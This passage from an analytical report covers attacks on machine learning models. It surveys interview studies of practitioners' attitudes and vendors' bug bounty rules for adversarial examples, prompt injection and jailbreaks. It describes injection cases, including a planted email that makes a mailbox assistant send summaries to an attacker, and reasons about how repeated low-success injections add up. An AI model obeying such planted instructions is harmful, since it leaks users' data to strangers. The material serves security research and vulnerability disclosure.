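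Inferring a developer's attitude from an undefended model is risky because very different attitudes can lead to one. The developer may never have heard of the attack, may believe nobody could carry it out on this particular system, or may think it is unavoidable or that preventing it is not worth the drawbacks. Only someone who believes the attack is possible can call it expected or accept the risk.

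### Whom the researchers asked

The four most detailed studies appeared between 2020 and 2023 and mainly concern older kinds of models, such as classifiers and forecasting systems. Although dated, they are still the fullest record of practitioners' reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues, all Microsoft staff, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. The sample was mostly cybersecurity firms, healthcare organisations and government bodies, and included no start-ups.

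The interviewers asked which of eleven attacks would affect the organisation most. Ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose model extraction and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as stickers on a road sign. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have come first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting discriminatory messages. They also point out that the organisations had no physical products, such as cars or drones. Each organisation could choose only one attack, so those that didn't choose adversarial examples were more worried about something else but did not necessarily consider them harmless.

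The paper's counts don't fully agree. In the introduction, 25 of 28 organisations lack the right tools to secure their models, but the figure in the findings is 22 of 25, which leaves out three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer. Adding those three to the 22 would give 25 of 28, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. The top-attack choices and the organisations in the table of industries each add up to 29, not 28. One extra vote would still leave poisoning first and adversarial examples far behind it.

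Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to learn how practitioners picture their systems. Two multinationals had earlier declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Participants first drew their *pipeline*, the sequence of steps from collecting data to running the model, on a digital whiteboard, then added any threats they could think of. The interviewers waited until then to describe three attacks and ask whether each was relevant. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but attributes the remote format to the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year is probably wrong.

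Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries with an anonymous online questionnaire of 32 questions. It covered attacks the respondents had seen, attacks they feared, and the relevance of five attacks from the research literature. The researchers also included a sixth attack they had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most had thought about their answers, though a few still reported high concern about it.

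The last of the four is the best source on people who had never thought about the subject. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, hired 21 data scientists and data engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and interviewed them for about 80 minutes each. The job offer did not mention security or privacy, so it did not attract people for their interest in either. The survey by Grosse and colleagues probably over-represents people interested in the topic, since nine people who looked at it declined because they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or thought it irrelevant to their work. Freelancers on Upwork tend to be young, though, and may not be typical of people who build models.

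### People who had not heard of the attacks

Nearly half of the participants Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know about attacks on models. One knew of security problems with data but was hearing about problems "at model level" for the first time. Another considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

The interviews suggest that this is because participants learned what their projects, employers and degree courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing, and nobody had come across the subject in an online course. Several knew it only from podcasts, social media or blog posts, which tended to describe attacks but not defences. The three who had encountered it at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence in detail. The exception was a participant who did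 defence work, met such attacks "all the time" and said that to many engineers the subject "sounds like a boogeyman".

Other samples show a similar lack of knowledge. Only five of the 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that they had working knowledge of the field. Grosse and colleagues report that a 2021 survey of 83 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness overall, with higher scores among people who developed models than among those who only applied them. The survey's score also counted awareness of ordinary cybersecurity, so it doesn't isolate what people knew about model manipulation.

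Practitioners can also have heard of an attack without connecting it to their own work. In a questionnaire after the interview, most of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants said they had at least heard of the common attacks, but five had not mentioned any until the interviewers asked.

This group shouldn't be counted as accepting the risk, and their first reactions aren't a reliable guide to what they would decide later. Mink and colleagues defined the attacks partway through each interview, and some participants immediately misunderstood who could carry them out and what would stop the attacks. It took a detailed discussion to correct these misunderstandings.

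### People who thought it could not happen to them

Many practitioners who knew of an attack thought their own system was not exposed to it. The survey by Grosse and colleagues has the best breakdown of their reasons. The table shows how often two coders both found each reason in replies where practitioners called an attack irrelevant. There were 49 such replies about adversarial examples and 51 about poisoning, and a reply could contain several reasons.

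| Reason for thinking the attack irrelevant | Adversarial examples | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot reach the data | 11 | 14 |
| The attack doesn't matter in this use of the model | 10 | 9 |
| Doubts about the attacker, such as a lack of motive | 7 | 8 |
| A defence is already in place | 4 | 5 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 |

Some of these reasons are sound. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, which makes poisoning by an outsider much harder. But respondents have to understand an attack to judge whether they are exposed to it. Five replies about adversarial examples discussed access to the *training* data, even though an attacker can alter inputs to a finished model without it.

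The interviews show that such mistakes come from treating attacks on models as ordinary computer security problems, which Bieringer and colleagues found people often did. Asked about adversarial examples, one participant said an attacker would have to know how the company deployed its model and which keys it used. Another took a "backdoor" to mean a malicious software library. An adversarial example can arrive through the same channel as any customer's input, but someone who assumes the attacker must break in may think the company's existing passwords and access controls are enough.

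Mink and colleagues report a clear case of this error. One participant's company offered its models to clients through an API, which lets other programs send inputs and receive predictions. The participant thought adversarial examples would be possible only if somebody got deep into the company's internal systems. Attackers can construct them by sending inputs and studying the outputs, so the API probably gave them all the access they needed. Another participant, at a company with sensitive financial data, expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a dishonest client with permission to query the models could still attack them.

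Doubts about the attacker concern people's motives and skills more than the design of the system. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants had such doubts. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the model.

This view had some basis at the time. In the survey, 24 of the 139 respondents reported that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of their descriptions clearly concerned attacks on models. Six described data breaches, four described other security incidents such as the theft of computing power, and nine were too vague to classify. One of the five involved job applicants who flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. In another, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Two more concerned self-driving vehicles that had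 misread images, though the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

The vehicle cases are hard to classify for that reason. Without an attacker, many practitioners would treat a misread image as an ordinary quality problem. Another survey respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one very common family of malware distorted the training of a detection model because of a badly configured filter. The damage resembled that of an attack, but a security team would probably not have recorded a vulnerability.

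Attackers may also be more common than the label "adversarial machine learning" suggests. A participant at a cybersecurity company told Bieringer and colleagues about ordinary criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems to run semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers study such attacks. This fits the evidence from phishing pages described earlier.

### People who thought it unavoidable

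This attitude is the closest to the expected-property view, and it is rare in the studies. The engineer who did not expect immunity from spoofing held it, as did the participant who reported the fraud and said that "there is no perfect security". That participant's company designed its system with the standard attacks in mind and relied on monitoring and vigilance, which it did not think anyone could fully automate.

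In a third example, a developer at a computational linguistics company told Bieringer and colleagues that the company could not make much use of automatically generated text because somebody might manipulate it. The company had apparently concluded that it couldn't make the component safe, so it limited how the product used it.

All three expected some attacks to succeed and still thought there was work to do. The engineer wanted information, the cybersecurity company monitored its system, and the linguistics company restricted its design. None of them took the position of a vendor who closes a report as "expected behaviour" and does nothing more. Four survey respondents gave the difficulty of defending against adversarial examples as a reason the attack was relevant, which is weak evidence of the same attitude.

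The six survey respondents who called adversarial examples relevant but not a security issue are harder to classify. One wrote that "it may be a case of overfitting". That could mean the behaviour is normal for such models, but overfitting is also a fault that a developer can reduce, as Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images showed. The respondent may have seen it as a defect for the modelling team to fix rather than a security matter. Grosse and colleagues summarise these replies under safety, meaning failures without an attacker, and warn that their respondents often confused safety with security. These replies are therefore weak evidence for the expected-property view.

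Few practitioners called the attacks unavoidable, probably because most knew too little about failed defences to be pessimistic about them. None of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of any ready-made defence tools. Mink and colleagues speculate that doubts about whether today's defences will last may also hold companies back.

### People who thought defence cost too much

When Mink and colleagues asked what would hinder a defence, participants often mentioned money, time and accuracy. One said that project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for it. The participant in defence work estimated that a company would need three or four very expensive specialists and that the total could reach millions of dollars a year.

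Participants disagreed about whether a defence justifies a loss of accuracy. One who knew the banking sector said that banks lose money when a model becomes less accurate, so the security staff should adapt rather than the modellers. Another thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat could make the whole project collapse. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off exists on at least some data, so neither answer is obviously wrong. Which is right depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and hardly any of the participants had the means to find out. Only one had tested a model for these weaknesses before release, and none monitored models for attacks.

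All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Most of the organisations lacked the knowledge to estimate the risk, so their reluctance may reflect unfamiliarity as much as cost.

Survey respondents reported more protective measures if they had encountered circumventions, expected to become a target or worked in organisations that had used AI for longer. These measures included general steps such as documentation and incident response plans. This suggests that organisations do more once the threat seems real, but the survey can't show whether awareness of the threat came before the measures. An organisation with better procedures may notice more attacks.

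Refusing to pay for a defence can amount to accepting the risk, but only if somebody with the authority to accept it makes the decision. In many of the companies that Mink and colleagues heard about, nobody had made that decision. One participant said that no one was responsible for security, and another that "nobody cares" about protecting the algorithms. When asked whose job it would be, participants variously named security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the owner of the company. The risk remained because no one had taken charge of it, but from outside this looks the same as a decision to accept it. Each of these people could easily respond differently to a later report of an attack.

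### Model builders and security staff

The four studies only partly support the expectation that model builders see manipulation as normal model behaviour while security staff see it as a vulnerability to fix. Of the four, only Kumar and colleagues set out to interview both groups at every organisation, but they count answers by organisation, so the comparison between roles depends on their description and a few quotations.

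Kumar and colleagues report that the engineer who didn't expect immunity had built models, while many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against manipulation. The researchers attribute this assumption to experience with ordinary software, where analysts assume that a large company has tested its libraries before release. It implies something like the defect view, because a successful attack on a library that is supposed to withstand attacks means that someone upstream failed to do their job. But the analysts weren't pressing for repairs. One said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

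Both groups tended to assign the responsibility to someone else. Several of the model builders in Mink and colleagues' study assigned it to security or IT staff. Many of the builders had little contact with those staff, and one described the two teams as living in "two different sets of worlds". In Kumar and colleagues' interviews, security analysts relied on the makers of libraries, and an organisation that rented its models from a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust ones. Some builders in Mink and colleagues' study also said they would look to software packages and cloud platforms for a defence. If the provider then replies that the behaviour is expected, there may be nobody who considers the problem their responsibility.

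Bieringer and colleagues' study included four participants from cybersecurity companies, and even they disagreed. One knew the standard attacks well and designed with them in mind. Another couldn't yet imagine how adversarial examples would apply in real life, partly because their company kept its development fairly closed.

The larger survey allows statistical comparisons by employer and role, but not between builders and security staff. The 15 respondents from IT security organisations were more concerned than the others about backdoors ($p = 0.002$), adversarial examples ($p = 0.02$) and *membership inference* ($p = 0.026$), an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. A $p$-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups had the same views. Because the group had only 15 people and the study made many comparisons, the last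 two results are only modest evidence.

Technical and non-technical staff did not differ in how concerned they were. The paper reports 48 technical respondents and 91 non-technical ones, but these numbers appear to have been swapped by accident, since machine learning engineers, researchers and data scientists alone total about 90. A swap would not affect the result.

Respondents' knowledge of model manipulation seems to predict their concern better than whether their job is technical. The 40 who said they knew the field were more concerned about every real attack in the survey and reported more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues point out that knowledge may cause concern, but people who are already concerned may also learn more.

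### Studies of language models and agents

The eleven attacks on Kumar and colleagues' list did not include prompt injection or jailbreaks. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) notes that by 2025, prompt injection was first on the list of risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Practitioners who build such applications today have far less excuse for not having heard of the main attack than those in these interviews had.

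Respondents in the older survey who were unconcerned most often trusted that attackers could not reach the data. That reason has also become harder to defend, because anyone who knows the user's email address can reach the mailbox assistant. The first two attitudes should therefore be less common among people who build these products, and more of the disagreement should be about whether the problem is avoidable and what prevention is worth. The older studies can't confirm this because they didn't cover such systems.

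Newer studies interview the relevant practitioners, but mainly about other topics. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who had built *agentic* products, in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. They worked on different product teams, most commonly in customer support, information technology and corporate services. The researchers asked how the agentic design affected the developers' awareness of product risks and their motivation and ability to address them.

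A developer who is unaware of a risk needs information, while one who is aware but unmotivated may doubt that an attack will happen or think prevention is too expensive. A developer who is motivated but unable to help may face a problem with no good fix. The participants are probably better informed than the Upwork freelancers, though, because the researchers looked for people with experience of addressing risks, at a company with an AI ethics board and its own governance tools. Product risks are also a broader subject than attacks.

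*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studies software practitioners as users of agents. Between June and August 2026, its researchers held interviews in English, Portuguese and Chinese, then ran an online survey to quantify what they had heard. They asked how well participants understood what agents did on their computers and how participants responded when an agent asked for permission to act.

Programmers who use coding agents may have to decide on the spot, dozens of times a day, whether to let the agent run a command. Approval is a real decision to accept the risk if the programmer understands the command and how someone might have manipulated the agent, but otherwise it involves little judgement. The study's two questions belong together because counts of approvals alone would not distinguish these cases.

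Security staff now use language models too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on 25 interviews with people who had experience with language models and worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The researchers used an open format, with brainstorming and flowcharts on a shared whiteboard, because it was unclear at the time whether and how these centres used the models. They list six earlier studies of AI tools in such centres, of which four did not cover generative AI and the other two each looked at a single organisation. Unusually for security staff, the participants have to judge the risks of a tool they use themselves.

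Two further studies concern *red teamers*, people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 of them from companies and universities about how they work and how they test for and reduce harmful output. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 AI practitioners, including students, about how they create or reuse test data, categorise harms and evaluate results. Sorting harms into categories is the closest any of these newer studies comes to the classification this report examines, but a category such as "dangerous advice" doesn't determine whether the developer has to repair the model. Red teamers can also find many failures without having to decide this.

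Staff who triage vulnerability reports have to decide whether an adversarial vulnerability is a defect, an expected property or an accepted risk. None of these studies set out to interview them or the bounty hunters who submit the reports. The triage staff's reasoning is easier to find in vendors' written rules.

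## What vendors' reporting rules accept and exclude

A researcher who wants to report the mailbox attack will first check the vendor's rules on what outsiders may report and what earns a reward. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) analysed these rules for 264 companies that sell AI products. Most of the companies didn't mention AI in their rules. Those that did were far more willing to accept reports about exposed data than reports about a model's bad answers.

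### How the study chose and read the policies

The researchers took companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories that range from model providers and code assistants to data science platforms. They left out companies that only sell AI consulting or have just put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they searched for a policy on the main bug bounty platforms, in web search results, on the company's own site and in its security.txt file, a standard place for a website's security contact. They found policies for 168 companies, ranging from detailed bounty rules to an email address and a few lines of text.

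Policies from 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme, such as a justification for an exclusion. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The first author then labelled the rest alone.

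They also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes up to August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Few other companies made such changes until 2023, when seven did. At least twenty did in 2024. According to the study, Asana, a maker of project management software, began accepting prompt injection reports in 2020, but the study dates this to March in one place and June in another. Either date would be surprisingly early, since prompt injection became a common topic only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

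Gartner's lists favour established vendors, so the results may not hold for small companies that build on other firms' models. Ten vendors in the sample ran private bounties whose scope the researchers could not see. A policy shows only what a vendor has promised to consider, and staff may accept reports that the policy doesn't mention.

### Most vendors have no rules about AI

Of the 264 companies, 36% had no public channel for vulnerability reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% offered only a contact address. Overall, 18% mentioned AI, and the share was highest among model providers, at 48%. Companies that sell data science platforms were the least likely to have a channel, and 68% had none.

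Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 *proactive* because their rules cover how to report AI vulnerabilities. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and usually describe what they will accept. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to their existing lists with little explanation. The last eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, exclude AI issues from the bounty but offer another address or form for reporting them, without a reward.

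The largest group, the 115 *silent* companies, accepts vulnerability reports but has no rules about AI. A silent company may still fix an AI vulnerability. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had no AI rules but patched a prompt injection that let attackers run arbitrary code through its coding agent. Of the silent companies, 49 use bounty platforms that have added AI categories to their submission forms. A researcher can select "prompt injection" on such a form without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

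The remaining 103 companies are labelled *restrictive*, which is misleading because only seven of them explicitly exclude AI vulnerabilities. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 companies have no reporting channel, not even a published security email address. They probably have no position on adversarial examples, so they shouldn't be counted as rejecting them.

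The study's totals also don't quite match. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that exclude AI make 53 that address it, but the paper elsewhere counts 48. Using 53 would raise the share only from 18% to 20%.

Companies that build on someone else's model may also receive reports about their product that concern a model they can't change. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies forward such reports to the model provider, or at least name the provider so that researchers can contact it directly. Otherwise, a report can easily end up with nobody responsible for it, much like the work that builders and security staff in the interview studies assigned to each other.

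### Which attacks are in scope

The table shows how many times policies placed each type of AI vulnerability in scope, meaning eligible for a report, or out of scope. It covers nine of the study's eighteen types. *Hallucination* means that a model confidently produces false statements.

| Type of vulnerability | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% of 9 |
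| Broken authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% of 8 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% of 10 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% of 7 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% of 5 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% of 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% of 11 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% of 7 |

The 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples is based on only five mentions, and one more exclusion would lower it to 67%. At most four of the 264 companies accept adversarial examples by name. Companies that don't mention them may accept them under general terms, or may never have considered them.

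Some percentages also differ within the paper. Its summary of findings gives 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but the body gives 42% and 14%. The counts support 45% for harmful output (10 of 22) and 14% for hallucination (1 of 7). The 17% may come from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of all seven mentions.

The pattern across types is more reliable than any single row. Piao and colleagues divide the 140 mentions into three groups. In the first, the policy describes a broken security goal, such as one customer reading another's data, and vendors accept 29 of 32 (91%). In the second, the policy names an attack on a model, such as prompt injection or poisoning, and the counts add up to 40 of 58 in scope (69%). The third group covers what a model produces, including harmful text and hallucinations, and 25 of 50 are in scope (50%).

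The mailbox attack could fall into either of the first two groups, depending on the report's title. "Text in an email can override the assistant's instructions" describes a prompt injection, which four policies exclude. The researcher would do better to use "A stranger can obtain an employee's contracts", because it describes unauthorised access to data, which none of the policies exclude.

But the difference probably has more to do with what the reporter has shown than with wording. Someone who can truthfully write the second title has shown that data left the account, which someone who has only made a chatbot write a rude poem can't claim. The counts also come from written rules, so they don't show how often staff accept reports worded either way.

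Piao and colleagues think the pattern supports the view that AI vulnerabilities need no special rules. On this view, a vendor should fix a flaw that leaks customer data whether the attacker injected commands into a database query or a prompt. Rewards are fairly consistent with this. Of the 33 bounty programs that published amounts for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. The maximum for an AI vulnerability never exceeded the maximum for a conventional one. Most of these vendors therefore seem to treat an AI report much like any other defect once they accept it.

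Whether vendors accept a report also depends on whom the attack harms. Model extraction threatens the vendor's own intellectual property, and Piao and colleagues suggest that this is why vendors accept reports of it so consistently. A data leak harms customers, whereas a jailbreak usually gives the user text they asked for, and any victim is a third party.

### Why vendors exclude reports

Some vendors explain their exclusions, and the next table sorts their reasons by the three classifications. A vendor may have given more than one reason, so the total is not a count of vendors.

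| Reason | Vendors | Example | Closest classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" | None; a defect would need proof of harm |
| Expected model behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" | Expected property |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" | None; a defect would need better evidence |
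| Low risk | 4 | GitHub: "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" | Accepted risk |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI: "cannot be fixed directly" | Expected property or accepted risk |

Only the seven vendors who cite expected behaviour clearly take the expected-property view. GitHub's wording is almost a definition of accepted risk. The vendors who ask for impact or reproducibility haven't said what they think of the underlying behaviour, and could regard it as a defect once someone demonstrates it properly. Several of the nine most supportive vendors say so in their rules. Five make exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm, and four for findings that are reproducible or come with a strong demonstration.

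The argument that nobody can patch the problem is harder to classify, because it is partly about what bounties are for. In July 2024, the rules for OpenAI's security bounty, hosted on the platform Bugcrowd, excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI still asked researchers to report these issues through a separate form so that it could use the reports to improve the model. It would have had little reason to collect the reports if it considered jailbreaks normal behaviour.

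Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives similarly practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other people is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. If one researcher gets a forbidden answer with a role-play about a chemist and another gets it with a role-play about a novelist, they may have found one flaw or two. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so a bounty could keep paying for them indefinitely.

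These are good reasons not to run an open-ended bounty for jailbreaks, and they would apply even if everyone agreed that jailbreaks were serious defects. A vendor's decision to exclude jailbreaks from its bounty is therefore only weak evidence of how it classifies them.

The phrase in the study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered many AI issues until October 2025. The rules distinguish a security vulnerability, which "requires a fix", from an *abuse risk*, a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google considered such risks "often inherent to product features" but still accepted a duty to limit the harm. Under its rules, the feature should usually stay, with protections against exploitation at scale, and Google paid between $100 and $13,337 for reports.

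It is unclear who reads safety reports sent through separate channels. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports and data scientists receive the AI ones, and they call for research into which departments do. There could be many such AI reports. The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerability reports. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of misinformation and misses security flaws that vendors fix quietly.

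### Google's separate programme for AI

Google and OpenAI have both changed their rules since the study's data ended in August 2025. Google's earlier criteria, from October 2023, had an entry for adversarial examples under the name "adversarial perturbation". Google (2023) accepted a report if an attacker could reliably make a security control misclassify something and gain from it, and excluded wrong classifications with no compelling attack scenario. Piao and colleagues quote part of this entry, "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", but credit it to Microsoft.

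The 2023 criteria also excluded issues that Google already knew about. For conventional software, this rule prevents payment for duplicate reports. Its meaning is less clear for language models, because Google knows in general that its models can follow planted instructions. A strict reading would exclude every new prompt injection, while a generous one would exclude only attacks it already knew about on the same product.

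In October 2025, Google moved AI issues out of the abuse programme and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a single set of rules and reward tables for security and abuse. By then, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight reward categories, two for security and six for abuse.

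According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's programme accepts attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters. It also accepts lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment and persistent denial of service. These are all results of an attack, and the technique used hardly matters. In SecurityWeek's account, adversarial perturbation no longer has its own entry, so an adversarial example would have to lead to one of the listed results to qualify.

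Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Google Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Reporting an attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either.

Google's AI bounty program accepts some prompt injections, although SecurityWeek lists them among the exclusions, together with jailbreaks and alignment issues. *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two qualifying examples from Google, both of which are prompt injections. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, which is nearly the mailbox attack, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion therefore presumably concerns users who manipulate a model in their own session.

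Google wants people to report harmful content through the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this function records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". On this account, harmful output needs correcting through later training rather than a patch for each report. Researchers get no reward for reports made through the feedback function.

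Google's bounties for its other products have also begun to cover AI. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the Chrome programme now rewards reports of problems in the browser's AI features.

### Jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has changed its rules more than Google has. Piao and colleagues listed it among the vendors that accepted reports of AI issues through another channel but didn't pay for them. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its safety and security teams triage the reports together and can move them between the two programmes, so the researcher with the mailbox attack no longer has to decide correctly whether she has found a safety or a security problem.

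The programme covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It also covers agents that perform prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Reports about leaked proprietary information and ways around account suspensions qualify too. If users can access data or functions beyond their permissions, the report belongs in the security bounty.

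A hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time. This makes the vague demand for reproducibility precise, and it spares the triage staff from chasing one-off results. But a fixed threshold can exclude attacks that matter. Suppose a planted instruction succeeds in 30% of attempts, so it doesn't qualify. An attacker who sends five such emails succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83,$$

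if the attempts are independent. Real attempts on the same model may not be, since a model that resists one copy of an email may resist them all. Even so, an attacker who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost doesn't need a reliable attack.

OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This keeps the main idea of the 2024 security rules, that bounties are for problems someone can fix. Under this criterion, a harmful flaw with no known fix has a weaker claim to a reward than an equally harmful one with an easy fix. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list amounts, but a news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, gives a maximum of $7,500.

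Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's public programme. OpenAI gives rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine as examples of what it won't reward. It does pay for some jailbreaks in private programmes. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a *universal jailbreak*. To qualify, a single prompt had to make the model answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI selected the participants and required them to keep all prompts and findings confidential.

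OpenAI later turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July 2026, after which only GPT-5.6 would be eligible.

The private programme avoids most of the practical objections to paying for jailbreaks. The five questions define the harm, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is bad enough. Requiring one prompt to work on all five excludes the many small tricks that work on only one. In effect, OpenAI has written a specification for this part of the model's behaviour and pays people who show that the model fails it. This is close to the defect view, even though the company otherwise excludes the model's jailbreaks from its public bounties.

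Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues report that it expanded its bug bounty because it believed safeguards would improve with time and attention, and that it actively sought reports about safety concerns in its Claude models. They also quote a bounty focused on "identifying and mitigating universal jailbreaks". They appear to attribute the quotation to Google, but it fits Anthropic's programme much better, since Google excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues consider Anthropic's approach more optimistic than shipping products that the vendor admits it can't directly fix, but they add that it may still lead to the familiar cycle of conventional security, in which researchers propose defences, break them and propose new ones.

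### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft's rules are the most explicit on adversarial examples. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's *bug bar*, the criteria its staff use to triage vulnerabilities. The supplement covers deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. It describes an adversarial perturbation as "a breach of model input integrity" that makes the model classify badly but doesn't necessarily give the attacker access to anything or raise their privileges. Its examples include a malicious file that goes undetected, a flood of false alarms that hides the real ones, and trolls who misuse certain words until an AI system bans those words and so blocks legitimate users whose names match them.

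Microsoft (2023) then added AI vulnerabilities to its severity classification. One new category, *inference manipulation*, covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model, including prompt injection and adversarial examples. A manipulated response that only the attacker sees was out of scope. Google applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks in a user's own session.

Microsoft currently classifies adversarial examples as "input perturbation" and rates them by the same consequences as prompt injection. The rating is Critical if the attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to do something first, such as click a link. An attack that only influences the model's output gets neither rating. EchoLeak, which needed no click and exposed the victim's data, meets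 the standard for Critical.

Other parts of the classification tie severity to what the attacker obtains. Microsoft rates copying a highly confidential model as Critical, the same as a no-click leak of a customer's data. If an attacker reconstructs records from the training data, the rating depends on how confidential those records are. The attacker must reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but Microsoft sets no number comparable to OpenAI's 50%. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's *system prompt*, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, as a vulnerability.

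Microsoft lists harmful content issues in a separate table and classifies each as in or out of scope for investigation, but doesn't rate their severity. The categories include hate speech, election misinformation, unfair treatment of demographic groups, and information about chemical or biological weapons that isn't readily available to the public. Microsoft is thus more open than Google to outside reports about content, and says such reports help shape later versions of the rules.

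Microsoft has given no sign of planning to loosen its criteria. In May 2026, as researchers used AI to find more and more ordinary software flaws, Microsoft (2026) said it was not changing its bug bar for the time being. The statement was about vulnerabilities in general and did not mention the AI table.

Many successful attacks with adversarial examples therefore fall below the two top ratings. Microsoft illustrates input perturbation with an altered image that a model misclassifies. The misclassification alone exposes no data and performs no privileged action. The same is true when the fake bank login page gets past a phishing detector because its logo is cropped. If a customer then types in her password, she discloses it, not the detector, and it is unclear from the ratings whether that loss counts. A report of this attack would have qualified under Google's 2023 criteria if the trick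 worked reliably, because the detector is a security control. The CVE Program's rule on inherently imperfect detection would normally exclude it.

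## The dispute over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

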